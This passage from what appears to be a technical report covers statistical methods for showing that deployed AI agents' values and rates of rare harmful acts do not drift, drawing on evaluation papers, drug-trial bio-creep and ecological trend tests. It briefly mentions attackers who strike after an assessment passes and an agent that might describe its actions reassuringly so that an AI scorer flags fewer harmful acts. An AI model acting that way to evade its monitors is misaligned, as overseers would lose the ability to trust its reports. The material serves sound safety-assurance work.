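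An agent's scores vary much more between repeated runs on some tests of ability than on others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points. That study ran coding agents ten times in each configuration on a set of 500 programming tasks, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). *AgentSWE* (2026) evaluated the same starting agent four or five times on each of five benchmarks and found standard deviations from 4.5 to 20.8 points.

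A long test helps because noise in single tasks averages out. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), an agent's result on one task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, while its total score varied by 0.6 to 3.9. Value tests often rely on conversation with a simulated user, which adds noise. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports a median standard deviation of 1.2 points on general tasks and systematically higher variation on tasks with several turns.

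The last column below gives the number of complete runs of each version needed to show equivalence within 2 points, assuming that the two versions' runs are independent and only run-to-run noise matters. Values under about ten are too low, because the normal approximation fails with so few runs.

| Source | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| *Claw-Eval*, general tasks | 1.2 points | 7 |
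| *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* | 0.7 to 1.8 points | 3 to 14 |
| *Accelerate Bench* | 0.6 to 3.9 points | 2 to 66 |
| Dong and colleagues | 3.1 points | 42 |
| *AgentSWE* | 4.5 to 20.8 points | 87 to 1,853 |

A standard deviation estimated from five runs is very uncertain, since the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The highest number in the table therefore illustrates the problem with noisy tests but is too uncertain to use for planning. Planning figures in these papers are also usually for detecting a difference rather than ruling one out. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Ruling out differences of those sizes at the same standard deviation takes about 10 and 39 runs per agent, respectively.

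These reruns don't measure how differently agents develop over time. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer, because it studied methods that let an agent revise itself and repeated the whole revision process. A researcher would need 33 to 181 independent runs per method, depending on the benchmark, to detect a gap of 1.2 points between two such methods. Runs of an agent that rewrites its own notes for six weeks may vary similarly.

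### What the runs cost

Researchers often limit repeated runs because of cost. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents that play video games, ran its full test ten times for only two open models and cites cost as the reason. To support a stability claim, researchers must pay both to give the agents a history and to test them afterward.

For the first part, Zheng and colleagues report that their 56 main runs, 40 of which involved conversation, took about 90 hours of processor time on H200 GPUs. If the silent runs took almost no processor time, one group of eight copies with 30 rounds of conversation took about 2.25 hours. At that rate, the 46 groups in the example above would take roughly 100 hours, and 215 groups would take about 480. Their runs on other models through commercial APIs cost only a few dollars in fees.

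Those histories were short. Generating six weeks of work with tools could require far more computation, and simulated users may not cause the same drift as real users. A developer with agents already in service has the histories but needs permission to test the agents and must restore a reference copy for each. The test should run on a saved copy of the used agent so that the questions don't become part of the original's memory.

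The amount of computation a test needs depends on whether its items are questions or tasks. For the listed questions, 215 used agents and their partners give 10,750 answers at 25 questions each. That takes modest computation for multiple-choice dilemmas, but a task with tools may take dozens of model calls. Dong and colleagues completed more than 60,000 agent tasks in their main evaluation. The design with 112 agents and 100 tasks is well within that scale, since it would take 22,400, counting both versions. The broader claim, with 117 agents and 1,000 tasks, would take 234,000.

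## Ruling out increases in rare harmful behavior

The customer-service company's margin of 0.1 points for protecting customer records is too narrow to test with any affordable study of average scores. An average is also the wrong measure for an act this rare. If disclosures rise from 0.2% to 1% of the situations that could prompt them, they harm five times as many customers, but the value score falls by less than a point. More than a third of 100-question tests of the changed agent would contain no disclosures.

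Averaging over agents can hide harm too. If 5% of agents lose 30 points of honesty and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 1.5 points, which is within the company's margin of 2. Questionnaires may also miss rare harm. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that the most severe behaviors may appear only in a few edge cases of the situation a question describes, and that a model will struggle to anticipate those cases when it answers.

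Asking each question only once also misses rare harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with safety training. The model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when each was sampled once, and 74% harmfully at least once when each was sampled 10,000 times.

The better target is the share of decisions in which the harmful act occurs. When this rate is low, a test often records no harmful acts, and the developer has to work out which rates a count of zero rules out.

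### The rule of three

If an act has probability $p$ in each trial, then $n$ independent trials all pass without it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(0.05)$ is very close to −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 clean trials, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956.

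*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that caused a patient to lose a limb or die. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

A good agent can still fail a test that allows no harmful acts. If its true rate is 1 in 100,000, it has a 26% chance of at least one harmful act in 29,956 trials. If the plan allows one harmful act, the upper bound on the rate is about $4.74/n$ for $n$ trials. The developer then needs about 47,400 trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, and the same agent has a 92% chance of passing. The developer has to choose the plan beforehand, because adding trials after seeing a harmful act raises the error rate.

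A developer who will claim safety only if no act on the forbidden list occurs can count all the acts as a single event and keep the bound of $3/n$. If some do occur and the developer wants a bound for each of the others, the bound has to be looser. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple version as $\ln(M/0.05)/n$, where $M$ is the number of kinds of act on the list, including those that occurred. With 20 kinds, reaching the same bound takes twice as many trials. Colombi and colleagues warn that if $M$ counts only the acts that never appeared, the bound fails more often than it should.

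The upper bound is also a poor estimate of how often the act happens. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators recommend the rule for assigning frequencies to some side effects, and that it can make side effects that never appeared in trials look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more broadly that using such bounds in later decisions to be cautious can backfire. A company choosing between two agents, one tested 300 times and the other 30,000 times, would see a hundredfold difference in the bounds even if both agents were equally safe.

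### A bound on the rate and a bound on its change

A stability claim concerns the increase in harmful acts, for which the company's margin, worked back from tolerable harm, was 0.02 percentage points. If the reference agent acts harmfully in 0.1% of decisions, a rise to 0.12% uses up the whole margin. The variance of a single yes-or-no decision is $p(1-p)$, so for two independent groups of decisions the earlier sample-size formula gives

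$$n = 2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999 \times \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.282}{0.0002}\right)^2 \approx 428{,}000$$

decisions per condition for two-sided equivalence. A non-inferiority test, which is usually enough because a fall in harmful acts is welcome, takes about 309,000. For customer records, with a base rate of 0.2% and a margin of 0.1 points, it takes about 25,000 decisions per condition, provided that they are independent.

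Testing both versions in the same situations reduces the required sample size only if they tend to act harmfully in the same ones. If the two versions fail independently, the discordance rate is about 0.2% and the paired calculation still requires 428,000 situations. If half of each version's harmful acts occur in situations where the other version also fails, that number halves.

The increase in the rate of a harmful act can't be larger than the new rate. About 15,000 decisions by the used agent without a harmful act therefore show that the rate has risen by less than 0.02 percentage points, whatever the reference agent's rate was. This method only suits acts that almost never occur, because at a true rate of 0.1%, the same number of decisions would include about 15 harmful acts.

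A clean record is weak evidence about relative change. If an agent's rate of harmful behavior rose a hundredfold, from 1 in 1,000,000 decisions to 1 in 10,000, most tests of 5,000 decisions would still find none. But a comparison can be informative even when one group has zero events. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* points out that a trial with no adverse events in one group and a moderate number in the other gives clear evidence of a difference. Similarly, 12 disclosures by the used agents and none by an equally large reference group would be strong evidence of drift, even though the ratio of the observed rates is infinite.

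### When the trial is a whole agent

The rule of three also applies to agents. If a developer follows 20 agents for six weeks and none drifts beyond the margin, the exact 95% upper bound on the share that would drift that far is $1 - 0.05^{1/20} = 13.9\%$. If a company has 10,000 agents with similar histories in service, up to 1,390 of them could still drift beyond the margin. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 agents with no drift beyond the margin, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

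Asking each agent thousands of questions doesn't change these figures, but it does help establish whether each of the 20 agents drifted. If the change in a single answer has a standard deviation of 40 points, as in the earlier example, each agent must answer about 1,100 questions for 20 stable agents to have an 80% chance of all passing their own tests at a margin of 5 points. But whether an agent drifts may depend on its history, such as a user repeatedly pressing it to cut corners, and the study contains only 20 histories. If one history in 50 causes drift, 67% of such studies will not include one, and asking the other agents more questions will not reveal its effects.

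### What a clean red-team test can certify

In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behavior. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's beliefs. The calculation compares a higher harm rate $p_1$ with a lower one $p_0$. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower rate. For $n$ clean prompts it is

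$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n.$$

With 520 prompts, the size of the widely cited AdvBench collection, and harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence. Someone who had considered the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. The result is weak partly because the two rates are close. The same 520 clean prompts do rule out any rate above 0.57%. But Kaur chose to test a halving because safety reports claim that improvement most often.

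Rarer acts require more clean trials. In Kaur's figures below, the lower rate is always half the higher one.

| Higher harm rate | Clean trials to shift the odds twofold | Clean trials to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials. At that limit, a clean result cannot shift the odds even twofold if the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For rarer acts, Kaur advises the field to require other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. A million independent trials would lower that threshold to about 1 in 720,000, while demanding a tenfold shift from 100,000 trials would raise it to about 1 in 22,000.

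Kaur argues that safety benchmarks of ordinary size work well for common harms, and so rejects some critics' conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, while accepting their criticisms. A model with a 1% harm rate would give no harmful answers to 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time, and a clean result shifts the odds almost fourteenfold towards the lower rate. Kaur adds that this result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. That comparison is less striking than it sounds, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful answers, so seeing only one also favors the lower rate.

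A test large enough to bound a rate can still be too small to detect a change in it. In Kaur's simulations, a comparison with 520 prompts per model has only a 22.6% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 1% to 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,679 prompts per model.

These numbers count independent trials. Kaur notes that an expert who sends 100 probes, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports harmful behavior on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

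Kaur's defense of benchmarks also depends on test prompts resembling those in deployment. A clean result bounds the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test, so it gives no bound for deployment if harmful behavior occurs mainly on other prompts. When Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. This difference may not matter for claims about deliberate misuse, since real attacks could resemble the benchmarks more closely.

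### When an adversary chooses the inputs

A bound on the harm rate estimated from randomly sampled conversations does not apply under attack, because attackers choose their inputs. A phrasing that makes an agent disclose records might turn up in one ordinary conversation in ten million, but someone who discovers it can use it every time.

Testing the agent under attack doesn't fully solve the problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Inderjeet Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can rule out an attacker who waits until the system has passed before interfering, because the test results would be the same without an attacker. A statistical bound covers behavior during the assessment, and extending it requires continued monitoring or restrictions on what an attacker can reach. In one of Singh's experiments, monitoring that could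 withdraw approval reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 task opportunities, although the system also carried out fewer tasks.

### Testing where the act is likelier

Most ordinary decisions give an agent no opportunity to disclose customer records. If one decision in 100 does, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a rate of 1 in 100 among those decisions. The developer can rule that out with 299 disclosure-free trials of such decisions, instead of 30,000 trials of ordinary ones. This assumes that the agent never discloses records in other situations and that the developer has correctly estimated how often opportunities arise. If they actually arise in two decisions in 100, the overall bound doubles to 2 in 10,000.

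Importance sampling extends this idea. The analyst samples from a source that produces more harmful acts and gives each one less weight in proportion. Angell and colleagues create such a source by adding a vector to a model's internal activations, which makes harmful answers more likely. For $k$ answers from the altered model, the estimated rate for the original is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)} \, h(x_i),$$

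where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that the altered model gives 100 times as often as the original counts as a hundredth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

The method requires access to the model's internals and an altered model that can produce every harmful answer the original can. It estimates the rate for one request at a time, but Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. The rate is even harder to estimate for long agent tasks, because the ratio is multiplied across every token and a few runs can dominate the estimate.

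*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) instead concentrates the test inputs on cases where a model is likely to fail. It reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for error rates between roughly 0.01% and 0.1%, which would be precise enough to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.12%. For a stability claim, though, the developer must search for likely failures in the used agent as well as in the reference. Six weeks of memories may cause failures in situations that the reference handles well, and a sample concentrated on the reference's weak points would rarely include those situations.

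### Graded scores and near misses

A yes-or-no score is the same for an agent that almost disclosed a record and one that never considered it. With a graded score from 0 to 10, an analyst can use the near misses to estimate how likely the most severe act is. If one run in ten scores above 4, one in ten of those scores above 6, and so on through two more steps, the most severe act has a probability of $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. Each step is common enough to measure with modest samples if the analyst can generate new cases similar to those that reached the previous level.

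*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) automates this. The method varies the prompts that produced the most severe responses, keeps the variations that reach the current severity level and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. With as few as 200 evaluations, it could estimate the probability of severe behavior using only the models' prompts and responses.

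Eshra and colleagues studied excessively long answers and pointless repetition, whose severity is easy to measure. Breaches of honesty may not build up as gradually. An agent could go directly from excellent conduct to fraud when it encounters a particular trigger, and near misses would then provide no information about the risk of fraud. Eshra and colleagues also generate their prompts artificially and caution that the probabilities are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

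### Forecasting from the tail

An evaluation with a million prompts will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred million, but ten billion prompts in deployment would cause about a hundred such failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) extrapolates from a small evaluation to estimate these rare risks. Each prompt gets a continuous risk score, such as a transformed probability that the model responds harmfully. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls in a nearly straight line as that score rises, and the method extends this line. For example, if one prompt in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 scores above 3, extending the line gives a prediction that one in a million will score above 6.

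*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the forecast assumes the line stays straight far beyond the data and the evaluation includes the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, predicting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Their solution is to fine-tune the model so that its tail becomes easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. This remedy is awkward for a stability claim because the fine-tuning could itself change the agent's values.

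A developer can measure a behavior in realistic conversations if it is common enough to observe. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations, has an unreleased model write the next reply and counts the misbehavior. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, but the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, when the actual rate was 35.2.

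Overall, these forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, because many rates hardly changed. For rates that changed by at least half, they beat that assumption in 8 of 11 categories. The method can therefore warn of large changes, but it can't support the company's margin of 0.02 points, which requires ruling out a rise of a fifth.

### Correcting for scorer errors

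*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who encounter a claim of zero events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. For agents, the answer depends on the scorer, which is usually another language model. If it detects a share $s$ of harmful acts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the flagged rate and the corrected estimate are

$$\text{flagged} = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{\text{flagged} - f}{s - f}.$$

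When harmful acts are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. In a medical example from *The First Positive*, a condition affects 1 person in 250,000 and the test wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 13,000, so only 4.9% of the people it flags have the condition.

Scorer errors also increase the required sample size. If the scorer detects 80% of harmful acts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, the company's non-inferiority test needs about 870,000 decisions per condition instead of 309,000. Having people check every flagged case removes most false alarms but doesn't find the harmful acts that the scorer missed. *CARE* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, acknowledges that its rate of confirmed bad outcomes depends on how many the initial screening catches. It describes the rate as conservative, but an undercount makes an agent look safer than it is.

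If the scorer flags no violations, the developer divides the upper bound on the violation rate by the scorer's detection rate. At a detection rate of 80%, the bound from 30,000 clean trials rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1.25 in 10,000. The detection rate is also an estimate. If the 80% comes from a test in which the scorer caught 40 of 50 known violations, the true rate could be about 68%, which would raise the bound to roughly 1.5 in 10,000. Because each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being too favorable, confidence in the combined bound is only 90%.

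The known violations also have to resemble the ones the scorer will face. Reading a random sample of unflagged cases checks directly for missed violations, but finding 3,000 harmless cases and no harmful ones only shows that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged decisions are harmful. That limit is as high as the base rate the company started from. Using the same correction to compare two versions of an agent also assumes that the scorer is equally accurate for both. An agent that has learned to describe its actions more reassuringly could commit more harmful acts while the scorer flags fewer of them.

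## Claims that cover long periods or many updates

The tests so far compare an agent at one moment with its reference condition. Developers often want to claim more, for example that an agent's values held through a year of use or ten updates of the underlying model, but a series of successful comparisons doesn't establish that.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose a developer updates an agent's model ten times and shows each time that the new version's honesty score is within 2 points of the previous version's. All ten claims can be true while the last version scores 20 points below the original.

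That figure is the worst case. If updates raise the score as often as they lower it, most of the changes cancel out. Ten random changes, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, give a total with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10} \times 1 = 3.2$ points. If every update instead lowers the score by 1 point, the total loss is 10 points. The risk is therefore greatest when something pushes each update in the same direction, such as repeated training to make the agent more agreeable.

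Larger studies of each update don't detect a decline that builds up over many updates. With 2,000 agents and a standard deviation of 10 points, an update that lowers the score by 1 point passes an equivalence test with a 2-point margin 99.8% of the time, and ten such updates in a row all pass about 98% of the time. Each result is correct for its own update, but none of the tests measures the total decline of 10 points.

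### Bio-creep in drug trials

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026), in *A victim of its own progress*, describe how it could arise among drugs that prevent migraine. Drug B passes a non-inferiority trial against drug A, and drug C later passes one against B. Doctors then assume that C keeps some of the benefit that A showed over a placebo, although neither trial included a placebo and nobody compared C with A. Small losses can build up unnoticed from one generation of drugs to the next.

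According to Gladstone and Vach, D'Agostino and colleagues raised the concern in 2003. Members of the US Congress later shared it, which led the Government Accountability Office to examine how the FDA had used non-inferiority trials between 2002 and 2009.

The best evidence on whether treatments were getting worse comes from trial registers, which list trials whether or not their results are published. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, searched a US register for non-inferiority trials from 2000 to 2007. Of 83 suitable trials, 74 had finished, and Beryl and Vach found results for 63. On average, the new treatments did better than the old ones. They concluded that bio-creep was "not imminent, at least on average", but warned that regulators could still approve individual treatments that were worse. Gladstone and Vach (2014), from the same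 research group, describe the average true effect in registered trials as close to zero, and cite a review by Soonawala and colleagues of 170 published trials that found the same.

These averages make a general decline unlikely, but they don't rule out a decline in one field or one line of drugs. If half of all new treatments are worse than the standard, Gladstone and Vach's simulations suggest that about 36% of those that pass are worse. The averages are even less reassuring for AI agents. Drug companies usually hope to improve the outcome that the trial measures, whereas developers may update an agent to improve its speed or coding skill and affect its honesty only as a side effect.

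Gladstone and Vach propose an additional margin, M3, to keep treatments from getting worse on average. It is narrow enough that fewer than half of the treatments that pass are worse than the standard, even if 69% of the candidates were worse. When the standard treatment succeeds in 90% of patients, M3 is 4 percentage points, and a trial needs 1,392 patients for 80% power. At a success rate of 80%, M3 is 7 points and the trial needs 694 patients. M3 limits how often a field accepts a worse treatment, but it doesn't stop losses from adding up in a particular chain of comparisons. Five passes with a 4-point margin could still allow a total loss of 20 points.

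### Comparing every version with the original

Lev and colleagues recommend basing the margin at least partly on the original drug's placebo-controlled trials, rather than only on its result in an earlier head-to-head trial. An agent developer can more simply rerun the original version alongside every new one. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a margin of 2 points, each comparison needs the usual 215 agents. Comparing each version with its immediate predecessor instead would mean dividing the 2 points among the ten updates, which leaves a margin of 0.2 points per update and requires about 21,400 agents per comparison. Comparisons with the predecessor are still useful for identifying which update caused a loss.

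The developer should also publish every comparison with the original, including failures, because reporting only those that pass raises the chance of a false claim, as it does when several values are tested.

Sometimes the original is no longer available. Suppose a provider withdraws it after the fifth update. The developer has already compared the fifth version with the original and found a change of −0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.5. A later comparison finds that the tenth version differs from the fifth by −0.5 points, with the same standard error. Both results pass with a margin of 2 points. To estimate the total, the developer adds the changes and combines the standard errors:

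$$d = -0.6 - 0.5 = -1.1, \qquad SE = \sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.71.$$

The 90% interval for the total runs from −2.3 to +0.1, so the developer can't claim that the tenth version is within 2 points of the original. Each further comparison adds uncertainty. The sum also assumes that the first comparison would have given the same result later, much as regulators assume that an existing drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials.

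A developer may also change a value on purpose, for instance by training an agent to refuse fewer legitimate requests. The original version is then the wrong reference for that value. The developer can announce the intended change and adopt a new reference, but should keep reporting the total distance from the original so that a series of new references doesn't hide it.

### Setting a margin on the slope

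An agent that accumulates memories over a year may drift gradually, and a developer who measures the drift every month can test how fast it grows. The margin for this test is the total tolerable shift divided by the length of the period. If the developer can tolerate a shift of 3 points over a year, the margin is 0.25 points a month in either direction.

Ecologists use the same approach to show that an animal population is stable. Dixon and Pechmann (2005), in *A statistical test to show negligible trend*, fit a straight line to the logarithm of population size, so that the slope measures proportional change per year. They then apply two one-sided tests to the slope. They propose a margin of ±0.0346, which corresponds to a population halving or doubling in 20 years ($\ln(2)/20 = 0.0346$). A less strict margin of ±0.0693 corresponds to halving or doubling in 10 years. They found significant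 evidence that any trend was negligible in only one of the four amphibian populations they analyzed.

The logarithmic version suits rare harmful acts, where a doubling matters whether the rate starts at 0.01% or 0.1%. For a value score in percentage points, an ordinary straight line is easier to interpret.

Camp and colleagues commented on the test in 2008. According to Dixon's reply (2008), also titled *A statistical test to show negligible trend*, they suggested using the same margin to test the opposite claim, that a trend is large enough to matter ecologically. This is the minimum-effect test applied to a slope.

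In an invented example, a developer follows 50 agents for a year. Every month, each agent and its own reference partner answer the same questions, and the developer records the difference. The developer then fits a line to each agent's 13 measurements, from month 0 to month 12. The 50 slopes average −0.05 points a month, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the standard error is $0.8/\sqrt{50} = 0.113$. The 90% interval runs from −0.24 to +0.14, just inside the margin of 0.25.

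Using one slope per agent correctly treats the agent as the independent unit. Errors in successive measurements of the same population or agent are often correlated, and a regression that ignores this overstates the slope's precision. Dixon and Pechmann's supplement, *SAS program code to estimate regression slopes and then test equivalence*, allows for such errors in yearly counts of breeding salamanders. With many agents, the spread between their slopes already reflects errors that carry over from month to month within an agent. A developer can also fit all the agents together in a mixed model that gives each agent its own slope. *Test of negligible trend (two one-sided tests approach)*, the documentation for an R function, recommends testing the average slope from such a model.

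The developer was lucky to pass, because a study with 50 agents would pass only about 40% of the time even if the true average slope were zero. It would need about 88 agents for 80% power. The result also applies only to the average. If true slopes vary between agents with a standard deviation of 0.7, about 39% of the agents are losing more than 3 points a year, while others are gaining.

### How the schedule affects the slope

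Following agents for longer makes each slope more precise. If a single monthly measurement has an error of 5 points, the error in an agent's slope is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{\sum (t - \bar{t})^2}},$$

where $t$ is the month of each measurement and $\bar{t}$ is the average month. For 13 monthly measurements over a year, this gives 0.37 points a month. Together with real variation of 0.7 between agents, it produces the standard deviation of 0.8 in the example. For seven monthly measurements over half a year, the error is 0.94 points a month. With 50 agents, the 90% interval would then extend about 0.28 points on each side of the average, so the study could not pass however stable the agents were.

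Monthly fluctuations that affect all the agents at once are harder to deal with, because adding more agents doesn't average them out and the spread between agents doesn't reveal them. They can come from a single reference run that serves every agent, or from a change in customers' requests that temporarily alters how all the used agents behave. If these fluctuations have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error in the example rises from 0.113 to 0.186. The interval widens to −0.36 to +0.26, and the study fails.

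A similar problem affected bird counts at Hakalau Forest, a wildlife refuge in Hawaii. Camp, Brinck and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating abundance and trends in a Hawaiian avian community using state-space analysis*, treated a change of less than 25% over 25 years as negligible. Ordinary regression attributes every departure from the line to counting error, whereas a state-space model also allows the population itself to fluctuate from year to year. For the endangered Hawaiʻi ʻākepa in open forest, regression gave strong evidence of a negligible trend, but the state-space model was inconclusive. Across ten species in two types of forest, with counts corrected for birds that observers had missed, one of the 20 trends was inconclusive with regression and eight were inconclusive with the state-space model.

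"Strong evidence" in that study meant a probability of at least 70%, a lower standard than most users would accept for a stability claim about an agent. The choice of model still changed the conclusion, so a developer should choose the model before seeing the scores.

### Late jumps and plateaus

A slope within the margin doesn't guarantee that the total loss stayed within its limit. Suppose 1,000 agents show no drift for 11 months and then lose 6 points in the twelfth. A straight line fitted to the 13 measurements has a slope of −0.20 points a month. With the same standard deviation of 0.8, the 90% interval runs from −0.24 to −0.16. The agents pass the trend test even though they lost twice the tolerable amount.

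An early loss that levels off can also pass. If agents lose 2 points in each of the first two months and then stay at −4, the fitted slope is −0.19 points per month. That amounts to a loss of about 2.2 points over the year, but the agents end the year 4 points below the reference.

The developer can catch both patterns by testing the slope and also testing the drift at each monthly measurement against the total margin of 3 points. Every test has to pass, as with a claim about several values, so the developer needs more agents. Ng (2015) simulated the trend test alongside equivalence tests that compare repeated measurements with one another and found that no single test was best in every situation. The monthly tests suit a claim that agents never drifted beyond the margin, while the slope is more useful for estimating how soon they might.

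Measurement timing involves a similar compromise. Taking half of the measurements at the beginning and half at the end gives the most precise slope for a given number of measurements, but does not show what happened in between. A monthly schedule gives a less precise slope but can show a jump or a plateau.

Researchers studying the Hakalau birds disagreed over whether to describe the counts with one line or several segments. Camp and colleagues explain that a real break in the trend is difficult to find when counts vary so much from year to year. The US Geological Survey later reported that the trend was generally upward from 1987 to 2010 but reversed for most species between 2010 and 2019. Hunt, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *Hakalau's moving castle*, found that most species were stable to increasing overall, but two declined as warmer seasons shrank the disease-free habitat at lower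 elevations. The conclusion depended on which years and which parts of the refuge the researchers examined. An average slope can likewise hide a group of AI agents that work under worse conditions than the rest.

### Whether drift levels off or speeds up

A developer who knew the usual shape of drift could choose a better model than a straight line, but two recent papers describe that shape in opposite ways.

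In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift within a conversation settles at an equilibrium. In one experiment, models had to keep rewriting a text as three formal bullet points while the user increasingly pressed for a personal, informal style. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. At each turn, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a model's probability distribution over the next words was from GPT-4.1's. The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing.

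To test for an equilibrium, they fitted the equation

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t,$$

where $D_t$ is the divergence at turn $t$. If $b$ is negative, high divergence tends to fall, and the equilibrium is $-a/b$. For the model LLaMA-3.1-8B, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, which gives an equilibrium of 20.4.

The negative values of $b$ are weaker evidence that something pulls the model back than they appear. If divergence varied at random around a fixed level, a lower turn would usually follow an unusually high one, and $b$ would be −1 even with nothing pulling the model back. Four of the six fitted values lie between −0.96 and −1.25. A slow rise hidden by noise could produce nearly the same values, and the conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns.

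Reminding the models of their goal lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% in the customer simulations. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for LLaMA-3.1-8B but raised it for LLaMA-3.1-70B from 14.8 to 15.7. Dongre and colleagues distinguish this loss of context from a departure from intended values and leave value drift to future work.

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) describes drift that accelerates. Rath scores groups of cooperating agents on a stability index from 0 to 1 that combines 12 measures, including tool use, response length and agreement between agents. The index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions during the first 100 interactions and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. If real agents behaved this way, a test that stopped after 100 interactions would underestimate the later rate of decline by more than half.

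However, these figures come from a simulation of 847 workflows, not from observations of deployed agents. They depend on the simulation's assumptions about how errors lead to further errors. Rath lists as a limitation the open question of whether systems eventually stabilize in new equilibria or keep degrading, so the two accounts might describe different stages of the same process.

Neither paper measured an agent's values over months, so a developer shouldn't rely on either to extrapolate a stability claim. Testing directly for acceleration takes a large study. Suppose the developer in the earlier example compared the average slope in the second half of the year with the average slope in the first. With 50 agents, the developer could estimate the difference only to within about 0.36 points a month, which is larger than the margin of 0.25, even if each agent's true rate of drift was the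 same in both halves.

### How long a claim remains valid

The 50 agents in the example passed for one year. If the developer extends the claim to two years, the same interval allows a loss of $24 \times 0.24$, or almost 6 points, twice what was tolerable over the first year. The calculation also assumes that drift continues at a constant rate. A claim should therefore expire when agents in service become older than the oldest ones tested, unless the developer has a good reason to extrapolate.

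Even a cautious extrapolation needs to account for losses that may already have happened. If $L$ is the largest loss the data can't rule out today, $r$ is the fastest monthly loss they can't rule out, and $m$ is the total margin, then the margin could run out after

$$T = \frac{m - L}{r}$$

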